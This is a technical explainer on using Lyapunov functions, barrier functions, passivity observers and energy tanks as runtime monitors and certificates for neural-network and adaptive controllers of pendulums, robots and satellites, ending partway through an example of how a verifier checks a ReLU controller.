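# Lyapunov functions as runtime monitors for learned and adaptive controllers

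## What is a Lyapunov function, and why watch one while a controller runs?

A Lyapunov function is a number computed from the state of a moving system, much as mechanical energy is. It falls as the system moves and reaches zero only where the system should come to rest. An engineer can show that the system must settle by proving that the number falls along every possible path, without solving the equations of motion. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov proposed the method in his 1892 doctoral thesis. Control engineers adopted it widely in the mid-twentieth century, when Kalman and Bertram (1960), among others, applied it to linear and nonlinear control systems and, in a companion paper, to systems that advance in discrete steps.

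A computer can also calculate the value of a Lyapunov function repeatedly while a machine runs and raise an alarm when the value fails to fall. A program that checks a running system this way and returns a verdict each round is a runtime monitor. Such monitors are of most interest for learned controllers, such as neural networks trained by trial and error, and for adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters during operation. Engineers often cannot prove in advance how either kind will behave.

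### A pendulum and its energy

One example of a system to control is a pendulum with a weight of mass m on a rigid rod of length l, friction at the pivot, and a small motor that can apply a torque there. Its *state* is the angle θ from the hanging position and the angular velocity ω. Together with the motor's torque, these determine how the pendulum moves next. A *controller* is a rule that turns the measured state into an action, here the torque u. ESA's *Control Systems* describes the same arrangement on a satellite, where sensors monitor the pointing direction, a computer calculates a correction, and actuators carry it out. The system and its controller, connected in this way, form the *closed loop*.

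A digital controller repeats a *control cycle*, in which it measures the state, computes an action and applies that action until the next measurement. The state at the start of cycle k is xₖ. If the controller is fixed and there are no random disturbances, each state determines the next one, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ). An *equilibrium* is a state that the closed loop never leaves by itself, so f(x) = x. With the motor off, the pendulum has two equilibria, hanging straight down and balancing straight up. The goal here is the hanging position, which we call x = 0.

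The pendulum's energy, counted from the hanging position, is

V(θ, ω) = ½ml²ω² + mgl(1 − cos θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The usual formula for the potential energy is −mgl cos θ. The extra constant, which also appears in a simplified form in the course handout *Discussion 2 Lyapunov Stability Solns*, makes V zero at the goal and has no effect on how fast V rises or falls. For a weight of 1 kilogram on a 1-metre rod, released from rest at 60 degrees, V starts at about 4.9 joules.

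There is no practical formula for the angle as a function of time. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, his lecture notes at MIT, gets around this by differentiating the energy along the motion. With the motor off, nearly everything cancels and leaves

dV/dt = −bω²,

where b measures the friction. The energy therefore never rises, whatever the swing looks like in detail. With the motor on, the same calculation gives dV/dt = −bω² + uω, and the second term is the power that the motor delivers. A controller that pushes against the motion drains energy faster than friction alone would. If it pushes with the motion, and harder than friction resists, the energy goes up.

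### Stability, and the conditions that imply it

An equilibrium is *stable* if every state that starts near it stays near it. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) defines this to mean that for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that ‖x₀‖ < δ implies ‖xₖ‖ < ε for all k ≥ 0, where ‖xₖ‖ is the state's distance from the equilibrium at step k. The equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and, for some δ > 0, every state that starts within δ of it also converges to it as k grows. A hanging pendulum without friction is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a small push leaves it swinging slightly forever. Friction makes it asymptotically stable. The upright position is unstable because the slightest nudge makes the pendulum fall.

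Lyapunov's conditions for asymptotic stability, in discrete time and for some region D around the goal, are these:

1. V(0) = 0.
2. V(x) > 0 for every other state x in D.
3. V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) < 0 for every state xₖ in D other than the goal.

The proof uses *sublevel sets*. The sublevel set for a value c contains all states with V(x) ≤ c. In the pendulum's sublevel set for 4.9 joules, no state has an angle beyond 60 degrees or an angular velocity above about 3.1 radians per second. Suppose a sublevel set is bounded and lies inside D. If the state is in the set now, V is at most c, and one cycle later V is no higher, so the state is still in the set. A set that the state cannot leave once inside is called an *invariant set*. Stability follows because V is continuous. Given any ε, we can choose c so small that the sublevel set lies within ε of the goal, and then δ so small that every state within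 δ of the goal has V below c.

The word "wholly" matters in discrete time because the state moves in jumps. Without that requirement, the state could jump over a ring of high V to a distant region where V is low again but nothing has been proved.

Proving convergence takes one more step. The values V(x₀), V(x₁), V(x₂), … keep falling but cannot drop below zero, so they approach a limit. Suppose this limit were a positive number a. Every state along the way would then have V ≥ a, which keeps it away from the goal. If V and f are continuous, the drop in V per cycle has a smallest value γ > 0 over all such states in the trap. After slightly more than (V(x₀) − a)/γ cycles, V would lie below a, which is a contradiction. Hence V goes to zero, and the state goes to the goal. The proof needs a smallest drop because values can fall at every step without approaching zero, as 2, 1½, 1⅓, 1¼, … do, never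 getting below 1. For this reason engineers often impose a stricter *decrease condition*, which requires V to fall by a stated amount in each cycle. The weakest form, non-increase, requires only that V never rise, and on its own it guarantees stability but not convergence.

In continuous time, the third condition requires dV/dt to be negative everywhere in D except at the goal. If the state moves according to dx/dt = F(x), the chain rule gives dV/dt = ∇V(x)·F(x), the rate at which V changes along the system's path. A stronger version of the condition, dV/dt ≤ −αV for some α > 0, makes V shrink at least exponentially, with V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−αt).

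The pendulum fails the strict continuous-time condition because ω, and therefore dV/dt, is zero for an instant at each turning point. Tedrake handles this with LaSalle's theorem. If V never rises, a bounded motion converges to the largest invariant set on which dV/dt is zero. A pendulum at a turning point starts moving again at once, so that set contains only its equilibria. Measuring the energy once per control cycle also avoids the problem. With the motor off, the energy lost over a cycle is b times the integral of ω², so each measurement is lower than the last unless the pendulum is at rest for the whole cycle.

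Lyapunov's conditions usually hold only in a limited region. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the goal. Tedrake's example is the one-dimensional system dx/dt = −x + x³. With V = ½x², the rate is dV/dt = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and positive beyond. The system therefore converges to zero from every start between −1 and 1, but diverges from a start at 1.1. Here the Lyapunov function gives the region of attraction exactly, but in general a bounded sublevel set on which V strictly falls is only part of that region. For the pendulum with the motor off, every start with less energy than the 19.6 joules of the upright position ends at the bottom.

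### Candidates, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

The first two conditions depend only on V, and an engineer can often confirm them by looking at the formula. The third also depends on the rest of the closed loop, including the controller. A function that meets the first two is a *Lyapunov candidate* until someone proves that it decreases along every trajectory in a stated region, which makes it a Lyapunov function. While the motor is off, the pendulum's energy, sampled once per cycle, is a Lyapunov function in the region below 19.6 joules. If a neural network controls the motor, the energy is only a candidate again, because the term uω depends on the torque the network outputs.

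Bof and colleagues call V a Lyapunov function if it never increases, whereas *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) requires V to strictly decrease whenever the system is not at the goal. The strict definition is safer when convergence matters.

A Lyapunov function is one kind of *certificate*, a function whose proved properties imply that the controlled system is stable or safe. The other common kind is the *barrier function*, which certifies that the system never enters a set of unsafe states. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) connects the two using a distinction from computer science between safety, which means that bad things do not happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually happen. Convergence to a goal is a liveness property. In the paper's convention, a barrier function h is at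 least zero on the safe set and negative outside it, and it must satisfy dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may decrease while the state is deep inside the safe set, but it must stop decreasing at the boundary.

A system can stay safe without converging. A pendulum clock's mechanism replaces the energy lost to friction, so the weight swings for years without touching the case. A barrier function can certify that the weight stays clear of the case, but no Lyapunov function exists for the hanging position, because the pendulum never comes to rest. Convergence doesn't guarantee safety either. For example, a pendulum with light friction might be released at 60 degrees on the right, with an obstacle at 40 degrees on the left. It would converge to the bottom if its path were clear, but it hits the obstacle on its first swing.

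Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) point out in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that every Lyapunov function supplies a family of barrier functions through its sublevel sets. A system that starts in a sublevel set never leaves it, so it never reaches the unsafe states if they all lie outside. Ames and colleagues consider this too restrictive when the only aim is to avoid unsafe states, because the system also cannot leave any smaller sublevel set it enters, and so cannot move back outwards.

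### Why learned controllers invite such a monitor

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a network that was trained entirely in simulation to turn a satellite to a chosen orientation, and then run on InnoCube, a nanosatellite launched in January 2025. The paper describes the gap between the simulator and the real satellite as a significant challenge.

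Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) reports that the US Air Force Research Laboratory has since let a network point a military satellite. The article presents the flight as the first of its kind, although the InnoCube demonstration came earlier. The satellite also carried two safeguards, a watchdog for unfamiliar situations and a set of limits on the satellite's state and the network's commands. Both ran in shadow mode, so they logged when they would have intervened but could not do so.

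Nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading its parameters. Training covers a finite sample of states, and elsewhere the network extrapolates in ways that no designer chose. In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) trained a network of 75,273 parameters to dock one spacecraft with another. It succeeded in 78.7 ± 21.1 percent of simulated episodes. A classical controller docked every time but broke operational limits in 33.1 percent of steps, while the network's overall violation rate was a third as high. The network's design includes no supervisory monitor.

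A monitor cannot observe instability directly, because it has only a finite record of the run. Yu and colleagues note that such a record can show a safety violation, because the system has visibly entered an unsafe state, but can never show a violation of stability, which is a statement about the limit of an infinite run. A pendulum that has swung for an hour may still settle in the next. With a Lyapunov candidate V, the monitor can test the third condition, that V falls along every trajectory, while the system runs. The test compares two successive measurements, so a breach shows at the second. A breach refutes only the claim that V always falls, and does not by itself show that the system is in trouble.

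The other advantage of checking at runtime is that it takes less computation. *Offline certification* means proving the decrease condition for all states in a region before deployment, and *online checking* means testing it during operation on the states that the system visits or is about to visit. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) compares the two by counting points. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points for a state of two numbers and a trillion for a state of six, whereas a single path needs only about 100 points at the same spacing. However, checking one path leaves all the others unchecked.

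### The simplest monitor

The most basic monitor runs these four lines once per control cycle, with `v_previous` set to infinity before the first:

```
x = measure_state()
v = V(x)
if v > v_previous: raise_alarm()
v_previous = v
```

The monitor needs only the measured state and a formula for the Lyapunov function V, not access to the controller's internals or a model of the system. It evaluates each action one cycle after the controller chooses it.

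Suppose the 1-kilogram pendulum has a friction coefficient b of 0.1 newton-metre-seconds and a control cycle of 20 milliseconds. While the pendulum moves at 2 radians per second, the network applies a torque of 0.5 newton-metres in the direction of motion. Friction removes 0.4 watts and the motor adds 1 watt, so V rises by about 0.012 joules by the next measurement, and the alarm goes off. With the motor off, the monitor raises no alarm as the pendulum comes to rest.

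The third line checks only that V does not increase. An engineer can require V to fall by at least 1 percent per cycle by comparing v with 0.99 times `v_previous`, but the required decrease has to suit the system. Friction removes at most 0.4 percent of this pendulum's energy per cycle, so the stricter test would raise an alarm in every cycle even when the swing is dying away normally.

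## Where does the function come from?

The pendulum's monitor can use energy as V because the formula is known from physics. For most controlled systems, an engineer has to construct the function. Lyapunov's conditions can be used to test a proposed V, but they include no procedure for finding one. Methods for constructing V differ mainly in what the engineer must know beforehand. Some start from complete equations of motion, others from recorded runs or a few sensor readings.

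### Mechanical energy

A robot arm has the same kind of energy function as a pendulum. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, write it as

E = ½ q̇ᵀM(q)q̇ + U(q),

where q lists the joint angles, q̇ their rates of change, M(q) is the matrix of inertias, U(q) is the potential energy, and ᵀ marks a transpose. As with the pendulum, motor power and friction change E, and now outside contact can add energy too. To compute E, an engineer needs the masses and dimensions of the links and a measurement of every joint's angle and velocity. The friction coefficients can stay unknown, because the formula does not contain them.

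Energy is a Lyapunov candidate only if it has its minimum at the goal. The energy E of a pendulum that should balance upright doesn't, because E is lower when the pendulum is at rest at any nearby angle. Engineers who design controllers by hand solve this by making the motor act like a spring that pulls towards the goal and adding the energy of this virtual spring to V. An engineer can add the same term for a neural network, but the network contains no such spring, and nothing in its design ensures that the sum decreases.

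### A quadratic function from a matrix equation

For a linear system, xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ, there is a complete recipe. The candidate is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive for every x other than zero (a *positive definite* matrix). One cycle later the value is xᵀAᵀPAx, so V changes by xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x. The engineer chooses the fall that V should show, −xᵀQx for some positive definite Q, and solves

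AᵀPA − P = −Q.

This is a set of linear equations for the entries of P. If every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1, which is exactly the condition for a linear system to be asymptotically stable, the equations have one solution, and it is positive definite. Otherwise they have no positive definite solution. Solving them therefore both tests stability and gives the Lyapunov function.

A small example shows why the recipe is worth the trouble. Take

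A = [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.9]]

and start from the state (0, 1). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the system is stable. The obvious candidate is the squared norm ‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂². With Q equal to the identity matrix, the matrix equation gives P ≈ [[5.26, 24.93], [24.93, 269.15]]. The two candidates behave very differently on the same run:

| Cycle | Squared norm | V = xᵀPx |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 269.15 |
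| 1 | 1.81 | 268.15 |
| 5 | 11.11 | 247.07 |
| 9 | 15.16 | 194.23 |
| 20 | 7.31 | 58.77 |
| 35 | 0.95 | 6.37 |

The squared norm rises for nine cycles, to about 15 times its starting value, and doesn't fall below that starting value until cycle 35. It rises at first because the 1 in the top right corner of A adds the second component to the first in every cycle, though both eventually die away. A monitor that tracks the squared norm would raise nine alarms in a row on a system that is working correctly, while one that tracks V = xᵀPx would raise none.

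Because Q is the identity, V decreases in each cycle by the current squared norm, which is 1 in the first cycle. Adding these decreases until V reaches zero gives V(x₀) = ‖x₀‖² + ‖x₁‖² + ‖x₂‖² + …, so 269.15 is the sum of the squared norms over the entire run. The squared norm measures how far the state is from the goal now, while V also accounts for the excursion still to come.

For a nonlinear system, the engineer can replace the closed loop with its linear approximation at the goal and solve the same equation. The resulting function is reliable only near the goal, where the approximation is good. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) starts from this limitation, since a fast-moving robot leaves that region at once.

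### Polynomials

A polynomial of higher degree can follow the shape of a nonlinear system further from the goal, but it is harder to ensure that the polynomial is positive everywhere it should be. *Sum-of-squares* optimisation requires the polynomial to be a sum of squares, a stricter condition that a computer can handle. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². In general, a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as zᵀGz, where z is a vector of monomials such as x, y and xy, and G is a symmetric matrix for which vᵀGv is nonnegative for every real vector v. Finding G is a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex optimisation problem for which efficient solvers exist.

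To find a Lyapunov function V, the engineer leaves its coefficients open, and a solver chooses them so that V and −dV/dt are both sums of squares after a small multiple of ‖x‖² is subtracted from each. If the controller is fixed, the unknown coefficients enter both requirements linearly, so the solver returns V and a proof that it decreases. The closed-loop equations must be polynomial or close to polynomial, and with most neural-network controllers they are not.

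The matrix G also becomes large. For a state of 12 numbers, typical of a drone, a polynomial of degree 4 needs a matrix with 91 rows, and degree 8 needs 1,820. Chang and colleagues add that the solvers are numerically sensitive, so the solutions often fail to satisfy Lyapunov's conditions exactly. They also cite proofs that some very simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, rely on results which imply that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists if the closed loop is smooth and converges exponentially. The two claims are compatible because a stable system can converge more slowly than exponentially.

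Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's program searches for a polynomial V that is a weighted sum of basis functions supplied by the engineer. It also needs a demonstrator, an existing controller that gives an action for any state but may be slow or lack guarantees. In each round the program proposes weights, and a verifier looks for a state where the resulting V fails. If it finds one, the demonstrator supplies an action for that state, and the program discards all weights for which V is not positive at that state or does not decrease under that action. In one test, on a cart on a spring with a movable weight, the program found a valid quadratic function of four state variables after 60 rounds. The demonstrator in that test optimised a simulated future at every step, which takes a lot of computation to do in real time.

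The result is a *control Lyapunov function* V. In every state of the region, some available action lowers V, but a given controller may not choose it. This suits a monitor well, because an alarm means that the learned controller raised V when another action would have lowered it.

### The value function of a reinforcement learner

In the matrix example, V was a sum of future costs, with the squared norm as the cost of each cycle. Reinforcement learning produces the same kind of sum. The *value function* J(x) is the total cost the controller will incur from state x onwards, and the critic is the network that estimates it. If the learner maximises rewards instead of minimising costs, its value function has the opposite sign. An engineer monitoring a learned controller may therefore already have a candidate Lyapunov function, obtained without equations of motion.

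There is a catch, which Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, take as their subject. Reinforcement learners usually discount the future by multiplying the cost k cycles ahead by γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1. If ℓ(x) is the cost of one cycle, the value function then satisfies

J(xₖ) = ℓ(xₖ) + γJ(xₖ₊₁),

and rearranging gives

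J(xₖ₊₁) − J(xₖ) = [(1 − γ)J(xₖ) − ℓ(xₖ)] / γ.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and J falls each cycle by that cycle's cost. With discounting, J falls only while the current cost exceeds (1 − γ)J. This condition can fail when the current cost is low but later costs are high. In the matrix example with γ = 0.99, a common setting, J rises from 234.5 to 235.9 and then to 236.4 before it begins to fall. Even a critic with no estimation error would therefore cause two alarms on this stable system.

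Long and colleagues repair the function by adding a correction term to J. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the term is also quadratic, and they find it with a semidefinite program. For nonlinear systems, they train a second neural network to supply it. They also relax the decrease condition so that V may rise on individual steps, as long as a weighted average of V over the next M steps is below its current value.

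Their simplest example is the system xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ, whose state doubles each cycle unless the controller acts. The best controller for the discounted cost x² + u² stabilises this system whenever the discount factor γ is above 1/3. The standard one-step method can prove stability only for γ above 0.809, and averaging over two steps lowers that bound to 0.623. A monitor that uses the relaxed condition must wait M more cycles before it can give a verdict, unless it can predict them.

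A critic is also only an estimate, most accurate in states that occurred often in training. If it keeps learning during operation, V changes from one cycle to the next.

### Training a neural network on the Lyapunov risk

A neural network can also learn V directly. Chang and colleagues train it to minimise a quantity they call the *Lyapunov risk*, computed over N sampled states x₁, …, x_N:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ)·F(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)².

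Each term corresponds to one of Lyapunov's conditions. The term max(0, −V(xᵢ)) is positive wherever V is negative. The term max(0, ∇V(xᵢ)·F(xᵢ)) is positive wherever V would rise along the system's path, and V(0)² penalises any value other than zero at the goal. A true Lyapunov function has a risk of zero. Training adjusts the controller along with V, starting from a controller designed for the linear approximation. An optional term, ‖xᵢ‖ − αV(xᵢ) averaged over the samples, controls how steeply V grows with distance and so enlarges the region of attraction.

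A low risk is weak evidence, because the samples may miss states where V fails. Chang and colleagues therefore pair the learner with a *falsifier*, a program that searches for any state outside a tiny ball around the goal where V ≤ 0 or ∇V·F ≥ 0. Each state it finds is added to the training samples, so the next round of training concentrates on the weak spots. Training stops once the falsifier proves that no such state remains, which means V is valid outside the ball. The falsifier requires the equations of motion and, because it uses the derivatives of V, a smooth network.

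The falsifier also rejects a network that outputs zero for every state, because V must be strictly positive. Such a network has a Lyapunov risk of exactly zero, but a monitor that used it would never raise an alarm. Without a falsifier, an engineer can replace −V(xᵢ) in the formula with ‖xᵢ‖² − V(xᵢ), so that V has to grow with the distance from the goal.

If the equations of motion are unknown, recorded transitions can take their place. *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, by Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, replaces the derivative term with max(0, V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ)), which requires only pairs of successive states. V is trained alongside a reinforcement learner and a second network that predicts V after a given action. The controller learns to earn reward while keeping this prediction low. The method works for robots as complex as a simulated quadruped with 58 degrees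 of freedom. However, the training loop does not search for counterexamples, so V remains a candidate Lyapunov function. The paper's runtime monitor uses the sublevel sets of V to estimate how far the robot might stray, rather than checking whether V decreases, and picks intermediate goals whose surrounding sets contain no obstacle.

### Measuring energy instead of computing it

All of the candidates so far are functions of the state, so the monitor has to know the whole state. *Time-domain passivity control of haptic interfaces* (Hannaford and Ryu, 2002) avoids this by monitoring energy flow. A haptic interface is a motorised handle that pushes back when the user touches a virtual object. A component is *passive* if it never gives out more energy than it has received, apart from any energy stored at the start. A combination of passive components is itself passive, and its stored energy cannot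 rise unless something outside supplies more. Under mild conditions this stored energy is a Lyapunov function. The monitor can therefore check a single suspect component by measuring the energy that passes through its connection to the rest of the system.

The *passivity observer* does this by adding up measured energy. If f(k) is the force and v(k) the velocity at the connection in cycle k, with signs chosen so that their product is positive when power flows into the component, and ΔT is the length of the cycle, then

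E_obs(n) = ΔT · [f(1)v(1) + f(2)v(2) + … + f(n)v(n)].

If a component starts with no stored energy, a negative total shows that it has generated energy, and the size of the total gives the amount. The component can be a simulation, a neural network or anything else, because computing the sum requires no model of the component or access to its internal state. The alarm rule also differs from the one for a Lyapunov function. E_obs may fall for many cycles while a compressed spring returns its energy, and the monitor raises an alarm only when E_obs drops below zero.

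Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues (2002), in *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems*, tried the observer on a device that simulated very stiff blocks, with a stiffness of 90 kilonewtons per metre, and ran at 1,000 cycles per second. When the user's hand approached at 200 millimetres per second, it moved 0.2 millimetres per cycle, so the simulated force could lag behind the correct one by as much as 18 newtons. This lag makes the block push back too weakly on the way in and too strongly on the way out, which adds energy. The handle began to bounce against the virtual surface. The first two bounces were passive, but after the third the observer's energy total turned negative, and it fell further with each contact. When the researchers switched on a companion program that adds just enough damping to remove the excess energy, the handle settled after about 13 bounces.

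A running total, unlike a function of the state, counts energy that the component absorbed long ago as credit, so the component can later generate the same amount without an alarm. For this reason, the damping in the experiment began only after eight bounces. Hannaford and colleagues therefore reset the total to zero whenever the force stays below 0.2 newtons for 10 milliseconds, which indicates that the handle is moving freely. With resets, the damping started about 200 milliseconds sooner and the handle settled after about eight bounces. Both limits need careful tuning. A single noisy reading could trigger a reset during contact if the waiting time was too short, and the handle felt sluggish even in free motion when the force threshold was far too low.

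The formula also assumes that velocity is constant within each cycle. *Sampled- and continuous-time passivity and stability of virtual environments* (Ryu, Kim and Hannaford, 2004) later removed this assumption. Zanella and colleagues show that if a motor's torque stays constant over the cycle and the angle sensor sits at the motor, torque times the change in joint angle gives the exact energy. The monitor then needs no velocity measurement.

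### Energy tanks around learned policies

An *energy tank* uses the same energy accounting to limit how much energy the controller can deliver. The tank is a number in the controller's software that starts at e₀ joules. In the version by Zanella and colleagues, the software subtracts the energy the motors deliver in each cycle and adds nothing when energy flows back. When the tank is almost empty, the software sets the torques to zero. The robot's mechanical energy plus the contents of the tank can then never rise by more than the energy the surroundings put in. This holds for any controller, including a neural network that somebody else trained.

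In the earlier pendulum example, the network's push adds 0.02 joules per cycle. The simple energy monitor raises an alarm after one such cycle, but a 0.2-joule tank lasts ten cycles. With the tank, a controller can add energy temporarily, as most useful robots must, without raising an alarm.

The usefulness of this guarantee depends on e₀, the tank's initial energy. Zanella and colleagues point out that an overfull tank preserves the formal guarantee but lets the robot behave arbitrarily for a long time. They recommend running the trained policy normally, recording the most energy that any run uses, and setting the energy budget slightly above that. An empty tank then indicates unusual behavior. They tested this on a simulated arm that had learned to open a door, measuring the budget over 100 normal runs and then disturbing the arm with an outside force. The policy kept using energy to fight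 the disturbance when there was no tank, but adding the tank stopped energy use at the budget.

Even with a well-chosen energy budget, the policy can use all the energy in one violent movement. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, therefore also limit how fast energy can leave the tank. Their robot finds its way through a maze by touching the walls. A policy trained without regard to energy completed the task well in training but easily broke the energy limits afterwards. A filter on the policy's output enforces the limits but can disrupt the task, so the researchers also trained the policy itself to respect them, which reduced its energy use.

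*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) applies a tank to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The network only proposes how heavy, damped and stiff the arm should feel on contact. Raising the virtual mass of a moving arm, or the stiffness of a compressed virtual spring, creates energy, which the software deducts from the tank. A separate step raises the damping, or reduces the requested increase in mass, until the proposal meets a passivity condition. Of 1,000 deliberately bad proposals, 50.5 percent broke the condition without this correction and none did with it. The correction enforces the condition by design, so this result mainly shows that the software works as intended.

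A second test, of 192 simulated attempts to plug in a connector, is more informative about safety. The system had the highest success rate of six controllers, 31.8 percent, but the lowest share of runs within the force and passivity limits, 95.3 percent. None of the six violated passivity, so the unsafe runs must have exceeded the force limits, which a passive robot can still do.

### Scores that resemble a Lyapunov function

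Some monitors for learned controllers use a number that falls during a normal run but has a different meaning. In a *Lyapunov density model*, the number measures how unfamiliar the coming states will be. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, explains that it is built from the negative logarithm of the training data's density, which is large where data are rare. The model G assigns to a state s and an action a the value

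G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) },

where P is the density of the training data and s′ is the next state. Suppose the density is 0.1 now, but even the best sequence of actions must pass through a region where it is 0.01. Then G is already 4.6, the value for the lower density, instead of 2.3.

If a controller always picks the action with the lowest G, the formula guarantees that G never increases, because G is never smaller than the lowest value available in the next state. This keeps the system in states like those in the data but does not bring it to a goal. In one of Kang's examples, a simulated hopping robot stood still because the limit on G was too strict. In practice, a neural network has to learn G from the same data, so its estimates are also less reliable where data are rare.

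Progress scores for vision-language-action models offer no comparable guarantee. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the normalised time remaining from such a model's internal activations. In a successful demonstration of length T, the correct value at time t is 1 − t/T, which by definition falls from 1 to 0. A linear formula fitted to these demonstrations estimates the value during new runs. The monitor compares the estimate with the schedule of an average successful run and raises an alarm when the robot is too far behind. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, the expected value at step 100 is 0.5, so an estimate of 0.8 means a lag of 0.3.

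Comparing the score with a schedule, rather than with the previous cycle, helps detect a stuck robot, whose constant score passes a test for non-increase but falls steadily behind schedule. However, no theorem connects a falling score to task success, and the evidence is statistical. A randomly chosen failed run received a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful run about 79 percent of the time in simulation and 78 percent on real robots, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

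### Choosing a candidate for monitoring

A Lyapunov function V that works well in a proof can be a poor choice for a monitor. In a proof, the state is known exactly and any decrease in V is enough. A monitor has to compute V from sensor readings in every cycle, so sensor errors cause errors in V. If V depends on a quantity that no sensor measures, such as a velocity that software estimates from successive positions, the estimation error also affects V. The decrease in each cycle should therefore be large compared with the change in V that a typical sensor error causes. Multiplying V by a constant does not help, because it scales the decrease and the error equally.

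The matrix example shows how much depends on this ratio. The function V = xᵀPx found above can fall by as little as 0.37 percent per cycle. The function W = x₁² + 10,000x₂² solves the same matrix equation for a different Q, and it falls by at least 18 percent in every cycle, whatever the state. The table compares the fall with the effect of an error of 0.01 in the measurement of x₂:

| State | Function | Fall in one cycle | Change caused by the error |
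|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | V | 1.00 | 5.41 |
| (0, 1) | W | 1,899 | 201 |
| (1, 0) | V | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| (1, 0) | W | 0.19 | 1.00 |

At (0, 1), the sensor error completely hides the decrease in V, while the decrease in W is more than nine times the error. At (1, 0), W is the worse choice because its large weight on x₂ magnifies the error in x₂, whose true value is zero. An engineer can choose Q to suit the available sensors and the states the system visits most, giving less weight to components that the sensors measure poorly.

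## What can be proved before deployment?

Before the system runs, a computer can sometimes prove that a candidate function V decreases along the system's trajectories at every state in a region, which makes V a Lyapunov function there.

### The claim and its ring

Let π(x) be the action that the controller takes in state x, and let f(x, u) be the state one cycle after action u. Offline certification sets out to prove that

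for all x with c₁ < V(x) < c₂: V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x).

These states form a ring around the goal, outside the sublevel set for c₁ and inside the one for c₂. Successful simulations cannot prove that V falls at every state in the ring, because a single untested state could be a counterexample. In practice the computer searches a bounded box of states, so it must also show that the next state stays in the box. If V falls throughout the ring and the next state always stays in the box, a system that starts in the ring stays in the sublevel set for c₂, and V falls to c₁ or arbitrarily close to it.

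The ring has a hole because the strict condition becomes impossible to check near the goal. V is zero at the goal and cannot fall by more than its own value, so the fall to be confirmed shrinks to zero as the state approaches the goal. For example, if V = x² and each cycle multiplies x by 0.9, V falls by 0.19x² per cycle. A verifier with an arithmetic error of 10⁻⁷ cannot confirm that fall when |x| is below about 0.0007.

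The claim does not cover states inside the hole, from which the system could in principle jump anywhere. An engineer can close this gap by proving that V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ c₁ whenever V(x) ≤ c₁. This is easier than proving that V decreases, because the next value only has to stay at or below c₁. The system then ends up near the goal and stays there, though it may never reach it exactly. For the 1-kilogram pendulum, a hole of 0.001 joules corresponds to a swing of at most 0.8 degrees.

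### The learner-verifier loop

Most current methods follow the same pattern as Chang and colleagues' training with a falsifier. A learner proposes V, a verifier searches the whole region for counterexamples, and the learner retrains on them until the verifier proves that none are left. A recent example is *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), a program for functions V made of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. In one round on an inverted pendulum with a neural-network controller, the verifier returned 15 counterexamples from different parts of the region. Before retraining, the program replaces each state where V fails to decrease with the worst violation nearby, which gives the learner a stronger correction. After each round of training, it also shifts the output of V's network so that V(0) is exactly zero,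 and the learner doesn't have to learn that condition.

The guarantee depends only on the verifier's last run, so careless training cannot invalidate it. However, the loop may never finish, either because the network is too small to represent a valid V or because the verifier runs out of time. Failure to finish therefore does not show that the system is unstable.

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that verifying a ReLU network V is *co-NP-complete*. One bad state is enough to refute a false claim, but all known methods for proving true claims can take exponentially long in the worst case.

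### How a verifier decides

A small example shows how the main methods work. Suppose the state is a single position x, the next position is x + u, and the controller is a network of two ReLU neurons,

π(x) = −½ max(0, x) + ½ max(0, −x),

which equals −½x. The candidate is V(x) = |x|, and the ring is 0.1 < |x| < 1. The claim is true because |x| halves in every cycle, but the verifier has to establish this from the network's weights.

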